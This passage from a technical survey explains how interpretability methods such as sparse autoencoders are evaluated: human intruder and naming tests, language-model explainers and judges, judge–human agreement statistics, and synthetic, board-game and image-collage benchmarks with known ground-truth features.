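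A language model can take the same test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, so it put the latents in roughly the same order. It tended to rate latents as slightly less interpretable than the humans did, which suggests it wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see. But the choice of model matters. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, barely above chance, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human scores.

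Paulo and Belrose also tried using a small embedding model to check whether a new activating excerpt is closer to other activating excerpts than to inactive ones. At first, its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.42. The correlation rose to 0.78 after the researchers trained the model on a similar task, using about 300 latents that already scored well on two tests with written descriptions. The training may have passed on some of the biases of those tests.

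In another variant, all five excerpts activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a latent were either on or off for a single concept, strength would make no difference and a judge could only guess, with a 20% chance of being right. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak excerpt among four of the strongest 51% of the time, but a strong excerpt among four weak ones only about 13% of the time. Perhaps the weak excerpts varied so much that one of them looked like the intruder, while the strong one was a clear case of the concept. Whatever the reason, many latents respond to somewhat different things at different strengths.

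### How many questions a latent needs

The human judges answered 10 to 20 questions for most latents. Suppose that a judge gets 13 of 20 right, or 65%. The Wilson interval, a standard way of computing the uncertainty of a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct answers, $n$ is the number of questions, and $z = 1.96$ gives a 95% interval. With $\hat{p} = 0.65$ and $n = 20$ this is

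$$\frac{0.746 \pm 0.230}{1.192} \approx 0.43 \text{ to } 0.82$$

The judge is clearly not guessing, since even the lower end of the interval is more than twice the 20% expected by chance. But the latent could be mediocre or excellent. If another latent gets 16 of 20, its interval is 58% to 92%, so the evaluator can't confidently say which is more coherent. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take around 350 questions per latent.

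Averages over many latents are much more reliable than scores for individual latents. The 64% figure comes from between one and two thousand answers, which is enough to compare whole dictionaries if they differ by a fairly large amount. Ranking individual latents requires either far more human answers or a machine judge that has been checked against people.

### Asking people for a name

People can find an intruder without agreeing on what the other examples have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues tested agreement separately. They showed 30 participants four segments from one concept beside four random segments from the same class and asked which set was more meaningful. Participants chose the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". On average, 56% of participants used the most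 common word or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

It is hard to judge whether 56% is high without knowing how often people would agree on a name for random segments. All the segments in a question came from one class, so people shown random segments of police van photographs might well agree on "van". The figure also depends on which names count as synonyms. The difference between "person" and "face" matters if the evaluator wants to know whether the classifier responds to bodies, but it may not matter for other purposes.

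Elisha and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also comparing the names of different concepts. For ACE, descriptions of the same concept had an average similarity of 0.41 and descriptions of different concepts 0.34, so the names barely distinguished one concept from another. MCD had a similar gap (0.47 and 0.39), and ConEx had a much larger one (0.52 and 0.28). However, each ConEx concept starts as a phrase that a language model proposes for a class, and ConEx then looks for matching image regions. It is therefore unsurprising that people find its concepts easier to name.

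Naming and matching tests can also rank methods differently. In the same study, ACE did better than MCD on the matching task, but 62% of MCD's concepts were recognisable to participants, compared with 50% of ACE's. The difference in recognisability could be due to chance ($p = 0.35$), but it doesn't support ACE's large lead in matching.

### Choosing between two images

Before sparse autoencoders became common, vision researchers tested whether people who had seen a unit's examples could predict its response to a new image, which is more demanding than judging whether the examples belong together. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for one unit of an image classifier, then two new photographs. One activated the unit strongly and the other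 very weakly, and participants had to pick the one that activated it strongly.

The study used ordinary photographs as a baseline and compared them with feature visualisations, synthetic images that a program creates by repeatedly adjusting pixels to increase a unit's activation. Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with feature visualisations. Without references they were close to the 50% expected by chance, so their success came almost entirely from the references.

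The researchers also compared units that looked especially interpretable with randomly chosen ones and found no significant difference in accuracy. This is some reassurance that hand-picked figures are representative, but only ten people took part, and the test was easy enough that a real difference might not have shown.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this test on 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time, and their accuracy was no higher for newer or larger models than for an architecture from almost a decade earlier. The test was easy by design, because the researchers took the new photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. When they repeated it on two of the models with less extreme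 photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations as references it was close to chance.

An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than almost all others. Participants had evidently learned to recognise the images that activate the unit most without learning much about how it responds to other images. The units that scored best on the easy test did not reliably score best on the harder one, so a ranking of units by their top-activating examples may change if the evaluator samples the rest of the activation range.

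Testing every unit this way would be expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 units of one older classifier would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. A large dictionary for a language model has many times more latents than that classifier has units. In their own study, they discarded more than 57,000 responses, mostly because participants failed checks on attention and effort.

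People can correctly predict which photograph activates a unit without knowing which part of the image matters. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who believes it responds to dogs' faces will usually pick the right photograph, because the two appear together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people know which part matters. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

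Participants were right 68% of the time with feature visualisations as references, and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs and other kinds of reference. Participants who saw no references were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They could often guess that the unit responded to the main object in the photograph and pick the copy in which it was still visible. The feature visualisations therefore added only eight percentage points. A test of what people learn from examples needs a group that sees no examples, because comparing scores only with chance can make the examples look far more informative than they are.

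### Coherent concepts that the model may not use

All these tests concern how a unit's activation relates to inputs, so a unit could pass them even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. For example, participants could presumably find an intruder among patches of asphalt from police van photographs, even though asphalt has little effect on the classifier's output.

Fel and colleagues warn that choosing concepts because they make sense to people invites confirmation bias, and they estimate each concept's importance to the classifier separately. They also tested whether seeing the concepts helped people predict the classifier's decisions on new images. In a task with huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as people who saw none, and the figure for ACE was 1.15. But in a task with two species of fox, people who saw explanations were less accurate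 than people who saw none, with figures of 0.87 for CRAFT and 0.78 for ACE. The participants may have misunderstood the concepts, or the concepts may have left out what the classifier was using to tell the foxes apart, and an intruder test would not have revealed either problem.

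## Having a language model describe and score the concepts

Because people can't inspect every latent in a large dictionary, evaluators often ask one language model to describe each latent and a second to predict, from the description alone, where the latent fires. Accurate predictions are evidence that the description is right. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Other researchers soon applied it to sparse autoencoders.

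### The procedure

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a typical version of this method to compare ways of training SAEs. They ran a language model on two million tokens of text and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. For each latent, they gave a model called the explainer 15 short passages that activated it, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a description of what the latent responds to in 30 words or fewer. One latent was active on "round" and "circular" in passages about bowls, craters and mosquito bites, and the explainer wrote that the latent fires on words for round or circular shapes.

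A second model, the judge, read this description and 15 new passages in random order, then listed the passages in which it predicted the latent would fire. The score is the share of passages it classified correctly. One passage mentioned the eleventh round of a competition. A judge that follows the description would leave this passage off the list. If the latent fires on the word "round" in any sense, that answer is wrong, and the score falls because the description is too narrow.

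### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues asked more of the judge. In their test, called simulation scoring, the judge predicts how strongly the neuron fires on every single token, on a scale from 0 to 10. With $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$ and $s_t$ for the predicted one, the score is the correlation

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

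Suppose a latent has activations of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 9 on the tokens of "The bag weighs 40 kilograms". If a judge is told that the latent responds to units, it might predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the actual activations. If it is told that the latent responds to numbers, it would put the 10 on "40", and the correlation would be −0.03.

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached a score of 0.8 on this test.

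A poor description can still get a high correlation if the evaluator pools tokens from several passages. Say a latent has activations of 6, 10, 6 and 10 on the four tokens of one passage and 0 on all four tokens of another. A judge that predicts 8 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second gets a correlation of 0.94, although it has explained none of the variation within the first passage.

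EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed two tests that need less computation. In detection, the judge only has to identify which passages activate the latent, as in Jin and colleagues' version. In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a framework for running such evaluations on millions of latents.

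Detection and fuzzing can catch different mistakes. If a latent fires on "kg" in recipes, the description "recipes" could pass detection because it picks out the right passages, but it should fail fuzzing because it doesn't help the judge choose between a mark on "kg" and one on "flour".

EleutherAI's detection test used 50 passages that activated the latent, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages that did not. The fuzzing test used 50 correctly marked passages and 20 with marks on random inactive tokens. A judge that always answered "correct" would be right on 71% of the fuzzing questions. The researchers therefore reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on the two kinds of passage and would be 50% for such a judge. This mattered because their judge almost always failed to spot the wrongly marked passages, and they suspected that the task was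 too hard for it.

Simulation is expensive because the judge has to produce a number for every token. EleutherAI found that testing five passages took about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens by simulation, compared with about 780 and 12 by detection or fuzzing. At mid-2024 prices, testing a million latents on five passages each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by detection or fuzzing. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so the cheaper tests are only a rough substitute.

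### Descriptions of image concepts

Feldhus and Kopf note that vision researchers were writing text descriptions of single neurons before language models made the method popular. The procedure needs few changes for images. A vision-language model looks at images that activate a latent, with the active regions highlighted, and describes what they share. A judge then reads the description and picks out the activating images from a new set. For fuzzing, the evaluator can highlight the right region in some images and a wrong one in others.

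Backgrounds can also distort the results of this test. If a latent responds to water, the description "ducks" may score well when the test images show office furniture and ducks on water. It would score badly on ducks in a farmyard and on empty ponds, so those are better test images.

### Choices that move the score

The evaluator has to decide which activation strengths to sample, both for the examples shown to the explainer and for the test passages. When EleutherAI tested descriptions on passages from the whole range of strengths, those written from the strongest examples alone scored lower than those written from a wider sample, because they were too narrow. The narrow descriptions might well have scored higher if the test had used only strong activations.

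Negative examples matter at least as much. If they are random passages, which seldom mention squares or triangles, the description "shapes" would score almost as well as "round shapes" for Jin and colleagues' latent. EleutherAI suggested taking negatives from passages that activate a latent with a similar direction. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write texts that should activate a latent, along with near misses that fall just outside its description. They tested 250 latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. With the first descriptions, on average 87% of the texts meant to activate the latent did, but so did 20% of the near misses.

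The share of positive examples also affects some scores. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used detection to score descriptions of experts, the sub-networks that divide the work in some language models. They reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged passages that are positive) and recall (the share of positive passages that the judge flags). A judge that flags every passage gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the passages are positive, but only 0.26 if 15% are.

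The inventors of an earlier method reported an F1 above 0.8 for most experts in a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives. In Lasy and colleagues' test, where 15% of the examples were positive, it averaged 0.38 on the model gpt-oss-20b. Their test also gave the judge stricter instructions and did not limit the positives to the strongest examples, so the class balance may explain only part of the drop.

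Limiting the length of descriptions penalises latents that respond to several unrelated things, because a short description can't cover them all. Without a limit, the explainer could list every example it has seen, which might raise the score without helping a reader much. Lasy and colleagues built each expert's description from up to 45 SAE latents. Going from 25 latents to 45 lengthened the description by about 90 tokens but raised the score by only 0.03. A fair comparison of two methods uses the same limit for both.

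Finally, the choice of judge affects the score. EleutherAI found that judges of different sizes gave the same descriptions different but correlated scores. Jin and colleagues scored five types of SAE with GPT-5-mini and again with GPT-5, and both judges ranked them in the same order. But the top four scores were very close. When the researchers retrained those four types with five different random seeds, their average scores were all between 0.930 and 0.931, with uncertainties of 0.005 to 0.012, so the order the judges agreed on was probably mostly noise.

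*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that pipeline choices account for most of the variance in description scores. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the settings match.

### Bad descriptions of good latents

A concept may score low because its description is poor. Liu and colleagues had an agent test each description, look at where it failed and rewrite it, for up to ten rounds. One latent's first description mixed up adding something with supplements. After five rounds, the agent had narrowed it to words for adding in several languages, including "append" and "bolt on", and the description then passed every test with new texts. Across the 250 latents, the average score on such tests rose from 83% to 93%. The latents had not changed, so some of the low initial scores were due to poor descriptions. However, the agent kept the version that scored best,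 so some of the gain could be luck.

Other latents have no good description in terms of the input. EleutherAI examined one that was active on function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common. The tokens it promoted as the next word included "her", "she" and "herself". "Promotes female pronouns" may be the right description, but a judge in a detection test can't use it without also predicting the model's next word.

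High scores can also mislead. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons by checking whether each neuron fires on all the inputs that fit its description and on no others. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which announced the original method, acknowledged that a description with a high score could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Latents from random networks can also get high description scores, so a high score doesn't show that the model learned the concept.

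### Agreement between judges and people

If a machine judge is to replace people, its answers should match theirs. Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer, can be misleading because two judges who both usually answer "inactive" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

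Several 2026 studies checked machine judges on small samples:

| Study | Who was compared | Sample | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasy and colleagues | Two people | 150 passages | 80.7% | 0.49 |
| Lasy and colleagues | People and a model | 150 passages | 85.7% | 0.60 |
| Jin and colleagues | Three people and a model | 30 latents, 450 predictions per person | 97.3% | Not reported |
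| Liu and colleagues | Two people, choosing among three labels | 40 latents | 70.0% | 0.58 |
| Liu and colleagues | Two models, pass or fail | Up to 250 latents | 80.4% | Not reported |

Lasy and colleagues' two human raters agreed on 80.7% of passages, but the kappa of 0.49 implies that they would have agreed on about 62% by chance. Liu and colleagues' raters agreed less often but had a higher kappa, because chance agreement with three labels was only about 29%. In Lasy and colleagues' study, the model agreed with people slightly more than the people agreed with each other, but both kappas have an uncertainty of about 0.15, which is too large to tell whether the model is a better or worse judge than a second person.

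Jin and colleagues' 97.3% agreement is probably much better. If people and the model had each marked a third of the passages as active, chance agreement would be 56% and kappa about 0.94. But the scores that people and the model gave to latents had a correlation of only 0.74, probably because most latents scored close to the maximum. With 15 passages per latent, one different answer changes a score by almost seven percentage points, enough to reorder many latents. The model is therefore more reliable at judging single passages than at deciding which of two good latents is better.

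The two models in Liu and colleagues' study had a harder question to judge: whether a description correctly connects what activates a latent with what the latent makes the model produce. The first judge passed at least 80% of the descriptions. If the second judge had also passed 80%, chance agreement would be 68%, and their observed agreement of 80.4% would give a kappa of only about 0.39. Two of the researchers, who rated 40 latents without seeing the first judge's scores, agreed with its pass decisions more often, on 95% and 92.5% of the latents.

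In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rate the coherence of 25 latents from each type of sparse autoencoder, and found a rank correlation of 0.74 between their ratings. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

### Rare latents and false alarms

Even if the judge applies every description correctly, its score can be misleading when the test has a much higher share of positives than ordinary text. Suppose a latent fires in 1 of every 1,000 contexts, and its description fits 90% of the contexts where it fires and 10% of the rest. On a balanced test with 500 contexts of each kind, the judge classifies 450 correctly in each group, an accuracy of 90%.

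In 100,000 contexts of ordinary text, the latent fires in 100. The judge flags 90 of these, but it also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 in which the latent is off. With $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ for the share of contexts in which the latent fires, precision is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.009$$

The latent fires in fewer than 1% of the contexts that the description flags.

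For half of the flagged contexts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A test with 20 negatives can't establish that, because even a description with a 10% false-alarm rate would produce no false alarms on such a test about 12% of the time. Measuring such low rates takes thousands of random negatives. An evaluator who only wants to know where the description goes wrong can use a smaller number of near misses. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses AUC, the probability that the judge ranks a random positive above a random negative. AUC doesn't depend on how rare the latent is, so a high AUC doesn't show that most flagged contexts are correct.

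### Latents that miss new examples

The opposite failure occurs when texts that fit a description don't activate the latent. EleutherAI had a language model write ten texts from each of 300 descriptions and found that, for many descriptions, none of the texts activated the latent. The description may be too broad, the language model may have written poor examples, or the latent may not activate on some cases of its own concept.

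*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests latents without using descriptions. For each latent, the researchers collected 15 passages that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly. A language model then wrote ten similar texts, and the sensitivity score is the share of these that activate the latent. In early trials, also giving the model a description of the latent made its texts less likely to activate the latent, which suggests that the descriptions were often misleading.

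Some latents that looked interpretable had moderate or low sensitivity, though ten texts give only a rough estimate for any one latent.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, instead paraphrased texts that activated a latent and checked whether the latent stayed active. Their SAEs, trained on GPT-2, keep only the $k$ strongest latents on each input. For rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128. The number of latents in the dictionary made little difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range of $k$, so an evaluator who looked only at reconstruction would have chosen the SAEs whose rare latents were least sensitive.

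The cause seems to be competition for the $k$ places. Many rare latents only narrowly get a place, and a small change in wording can push them out. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94% of cases, and those furthest from it in 0.6%.

A latent that stops activating after a paraphrase isn't always faulty. If the "units of measurement" latent in GPT-2 really tracks the word "units", it should stop activating when someone replaces that word with "measures". Huang and colleagues also excluded latents active on less than 0.5% of inputs from their averages, because they had too few examples of each. The units latent is almost 40 times rarer than that cutoff.

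## Testing recovery when the true features are known

Intruder tests and description scores cannot show how many of a model's features a dictionary has found. An evaluator can test a discovery method for this by making up features, computing activations from them and counting how many the method finds.

### Building the test

The evaluator first decides how many features there are and gives each one a direction. Imitating superposition requires more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. The evaluator then chooses how often each feature fires and which others it fires with. In the simplest version, features fire independently and equally often. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a version with co-occurrence, in which the features are divided into equal groups and only features from one group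 fire on each input.

A program then generates the activations. For each input, it draws which features are present and how strong they are, and adds them up:

$$x = \sum_i b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and $c_i$ is its strength. The discovery method gets only the activations $x$. After training, the evaluator compares the learned directions with the true ones. The evaluator also compares the inputs on which each latent fires with the inputs on which each feature was present.

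### Measuring recovery

The simplest measure takes each true feature and finds the latent whose direction is closest to it:

$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

Researchers report the average over all features, or the share of features above a threshold such as 0.8 or 0.9. Suppose three features have these cosines with three latents:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
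| Feature A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Feature B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Feature C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

A and B both match latent 1, and latent 2 doesn't resemble any of the features. But the best matches are still 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and their average of 0.90 makes it seem that the dictionary found all three features.

One-to-one matching prevents this by using each latent only once. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine under the pairing with the highest total. Here the best pairing is A with latent 1, B with latent 2 and C with latent 3, which gives $(0.95 + 0.20 + 0.85)/3 \approx 0.67$. Swapping latents 1 and 2 would lower the average to 0.62. For large dictionaries, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one.

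Double counting at such high cosines is possible only if the features are similar. Cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 correspond to angles of 18° and 26°, so A and B can be at most 44° apart. If two features are at right angles, no latent can have a cosine above 0.71 with both, and the combined beak-and-feathers latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A threshold of 0.8 therefore prevents most double counting when the true directions are nearly perpendicular, but not when some of them are similar, as the directions for two breeds of dog might be.

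MCC has a weakness of its own when the dictionary is small. With $m$ latents and $G$ true features, it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, G)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairing}} \lvert \cos(f_i, d_j) \rvert$$

If there are fewer latents than features, the average covers only as many pairs as there are latents, so features left without a latent don't lower the score. Random directions also score above zero on both measures. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it.

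The first two measures compare only directions, but a latent also has to fire on the right inputs. The third measure matches each latent with a feature and computes the latent's F1 score as a detector of that feature. If a feature is present in 100 inputs and its latent fires on 150, including 90 of those 100, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.72.

A dictionary can contain all the right directions while its latents fire for the wrong features. Shuffling the directions among the latents of a perfect dictionary has this effect. The set of directions hasn't changed, so MCC is still 1, but each latent now fires for one feature and adds the direction of another. If the evaluator matches latents to features by direction, F1 drops sharply. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, uses a shuffled dictionary as one of several deliberately damaged controls, along with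 a "perfect oracle" that scores 1 on both measures.

### High explained variance with few features recovered

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can do very well on small tests. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a small network had to represent 32 features with 8 numbers. It represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest, so the test counted only those 22. With about four latents active, TopK, the type of SAE that keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each input, recovered all 22 in each of three runs. An SAE with the usual sparsity penalty recovered 77% of them on average at the same sparsity, but only 15% with about 15 latents active.

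Korznikov and colleagues wanted a test closer to practice, where a dictionary may have 32 or more times as many latents as dimensions. They report that earlier artificial tests typically used a factor of about two. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active per input on average. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the true values. The types were TopK; BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch, so that some inputs get more than others; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka.

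When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three methods explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a second version, the firing rates ranged from about 6% of inputs down to 0.0003%, because in real models a few latents fire often and most fire rarely. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Explained variance did not reflect this roughly fivefold difference in recovery.

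Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent ones, so weighting each feature by how often it fires would change the result considerably. With these firing rates, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. TopK may therefore have found nearly everything present in a typical input, though this is of little help to someone looking for a rare concept. However, the rarest features appear only once in about 300,000 inputs, so TopK could have missed some features because it had too few examples of them.

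This counterexample shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery. SAEs trained on real language models may recover more or less than 7% to 9% of the features, because the percentages depend on the firing rates, the number of dimensions and the number of active features, and nobody knows the right values for a real model.

The set-up is also harder than it looks. With 20 features active at once in only 100 dimensions, the weighted sum that the encoder uses to detect one feature picks up noise from the others. This noise has a standard deviation of nearly half the feature's strength, so even a dictionary with the right directions would often fire at the wrong times. TopK's success with equal firing rates shows that finding the directions is possible in that case, but no type came close when the rates were uneven.

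Korznikov and colleagues attributed TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves training less room to find a different solution. They then trained TopK on activations from Gemma 2 2B and found that versions with random, frozen parts remained competitive with the fully trained one. They concluded that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified test. This doesn't quite follow, because the comparison on Gemma used scores that they consider unable to show whether an SAE has found the right features. TopK might still recover more features than the others on real activations without those scores showing it.

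### Adding hierarchy and correlation

Concepts in real data are rarely independent. A photograph of a golden retriever is also a photograph of a dog, and snow often appears with skis. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test that includes such relations. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average and firing rates from 0.05% to about 40%.

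Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and each parent has four children. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time. If "animal" were a root, "dog" and "bird" could be two of its children, and "golden retriever" could be a child of "dog". To make features correlate, the program draws correlated random numbers, one per feature, and a feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold that depends on its firing rate.

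Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because they assume that real models also have more features than any dictionary has latents. They trained five types of SAE at several sparsity levels. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.97, so the activations contained nearly all the information needed to detect them. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision.

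Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance in this test but did poorly on MCC and F1. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the other types reconstructed the activations less well, but the Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better while recovering the features worse. They had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlaps between feature directions. With a real model, where the true features are unknown, researchers would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

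Measures of recovery can also move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths vary more, MCC rose for every type of SAE but F1 fell. Greater variation makes a direction easier to find, but it also produces more weak firings that are hard to tell from noise.

Knowing the true features also doesn't settle which type of SAE is best. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four types on SynthSAEBench. With 20 active latents, Matryoshka had the lowest average best cosine (0.31) and TopK the highest (0.64). Matryoshka had the best MCC in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, which did not include TopK. The two teams used different measures of recovery and different training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found many dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 and changed the training to reduce them, which might explain part of the difference.

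How sparsity affects recovery is also unsettled. All four types in Korznikov and colleagues' run had better average cosines with 100 active latents than with 20, even though the data have only 34 active features on average. But in the small network with 22 features, recovery was worse with more active latents.

### Board games

Board games let researchers study a trained model's activations while knowing the facts about each input. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained on records of chess games and the other on records of Othello games. The models read only lists of moves, not board positions. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which suggests it keeps track of where the pieces are.

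A program can compute the exact position after every move, so the researchers could use facts such as "there is a knight on f3" as known concepts. Chess has 768 of these (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128. The researchers also tested some chess strategy concepts, such as whether a piece is pinned.

They scored SAEs in two ways. For coverage, they found the single latent with the best F1 for each fact, trying ten activation thresholds, and averaged these F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find latents that were at least 95% precise for some fact. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever any of its latents fired, and compared the predicted board with the real one. The best scores were:

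| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe (a classifier trained on the true boards) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage, probably because many latents respond to a piece only in particular situations. Suppose ten latents each fire only on a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3. Each has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.1, so the best F1, which is the coverage score for this fact, is 0.18. Together they detect every such knight, so reconstruction is perfect. An evaluator who wants one latent per concept should look at coverage, and one who wants to know whether the dictionary has kept the information should look at reconstruction.

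The results from the random network show that the SAEs' good reconstruction scores aren't only due to the moves revealing the board. The linear probe results show that the SAEs still missed some information. SAEs with 8,192 latents also did better on these tests than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual scores, loss recovered and L0.

But the answer key lists facts about the board, which may not be the features the model uses. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable latents usually track "my king" or "my opponent's king" rather than the white or black king. They therefore used only activations from just before White's moves, where "mine" always means "white". If they had included Black's moves, a latent that tracked the player's own king perfectly would have looked wrong about half the time. This kind of mistake would be much harder to notice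 in language, where nobody can list all the plausible ways to divide up the facts.

Othello also differs from language in how many features are active at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionaries for an Othello model had far more active latents than those for language models. In some later parts of the network, the number of active latents (L0) came close to 128, the number of dimensions. A method that works with such dense activations may not be the best one for language.

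### Image collages

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of objects such as gems, birds and potions, and combined them into collages of four. They made 12 datasets, each with between 9 and 20 different objects, and ran the collages through four trained vision models. They then trained dictionaries on the activations, giving each dictionary exactly as many latents as its dataset had objects. A good dictionary should have one latent for each object.

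For each object, the score is the accuracy of the best latent at the best threshold:

$$\text{accuracy}_j = \max_{\lambda,\, i}\; P\bigl((z_i > \lambda) = y_j\bigr)$$

where $y_j$ records whether object $j$ is in the collage. Standard SAEs averaged between 80% and 83%. The researchers' own method, A-SAE, which requires every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, scored 95% to 96%.

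The 80% is less impressive than it looks, because most objects are absent from most collages. With 20 objects and four in each collage, a latent that never fires scores 80%. With nine objects, it scores 56%. Since the evaluator picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy, almost any latent can do at least as well as one that never fires. Balanced accuracy would have made the scores easier to interpret, but the high baseline can't explain an advantage as large as A-SAE's. On collages of flowers, with activations from the classifier ResNet50, A-SAE scored 99% and TopK scored 74%.

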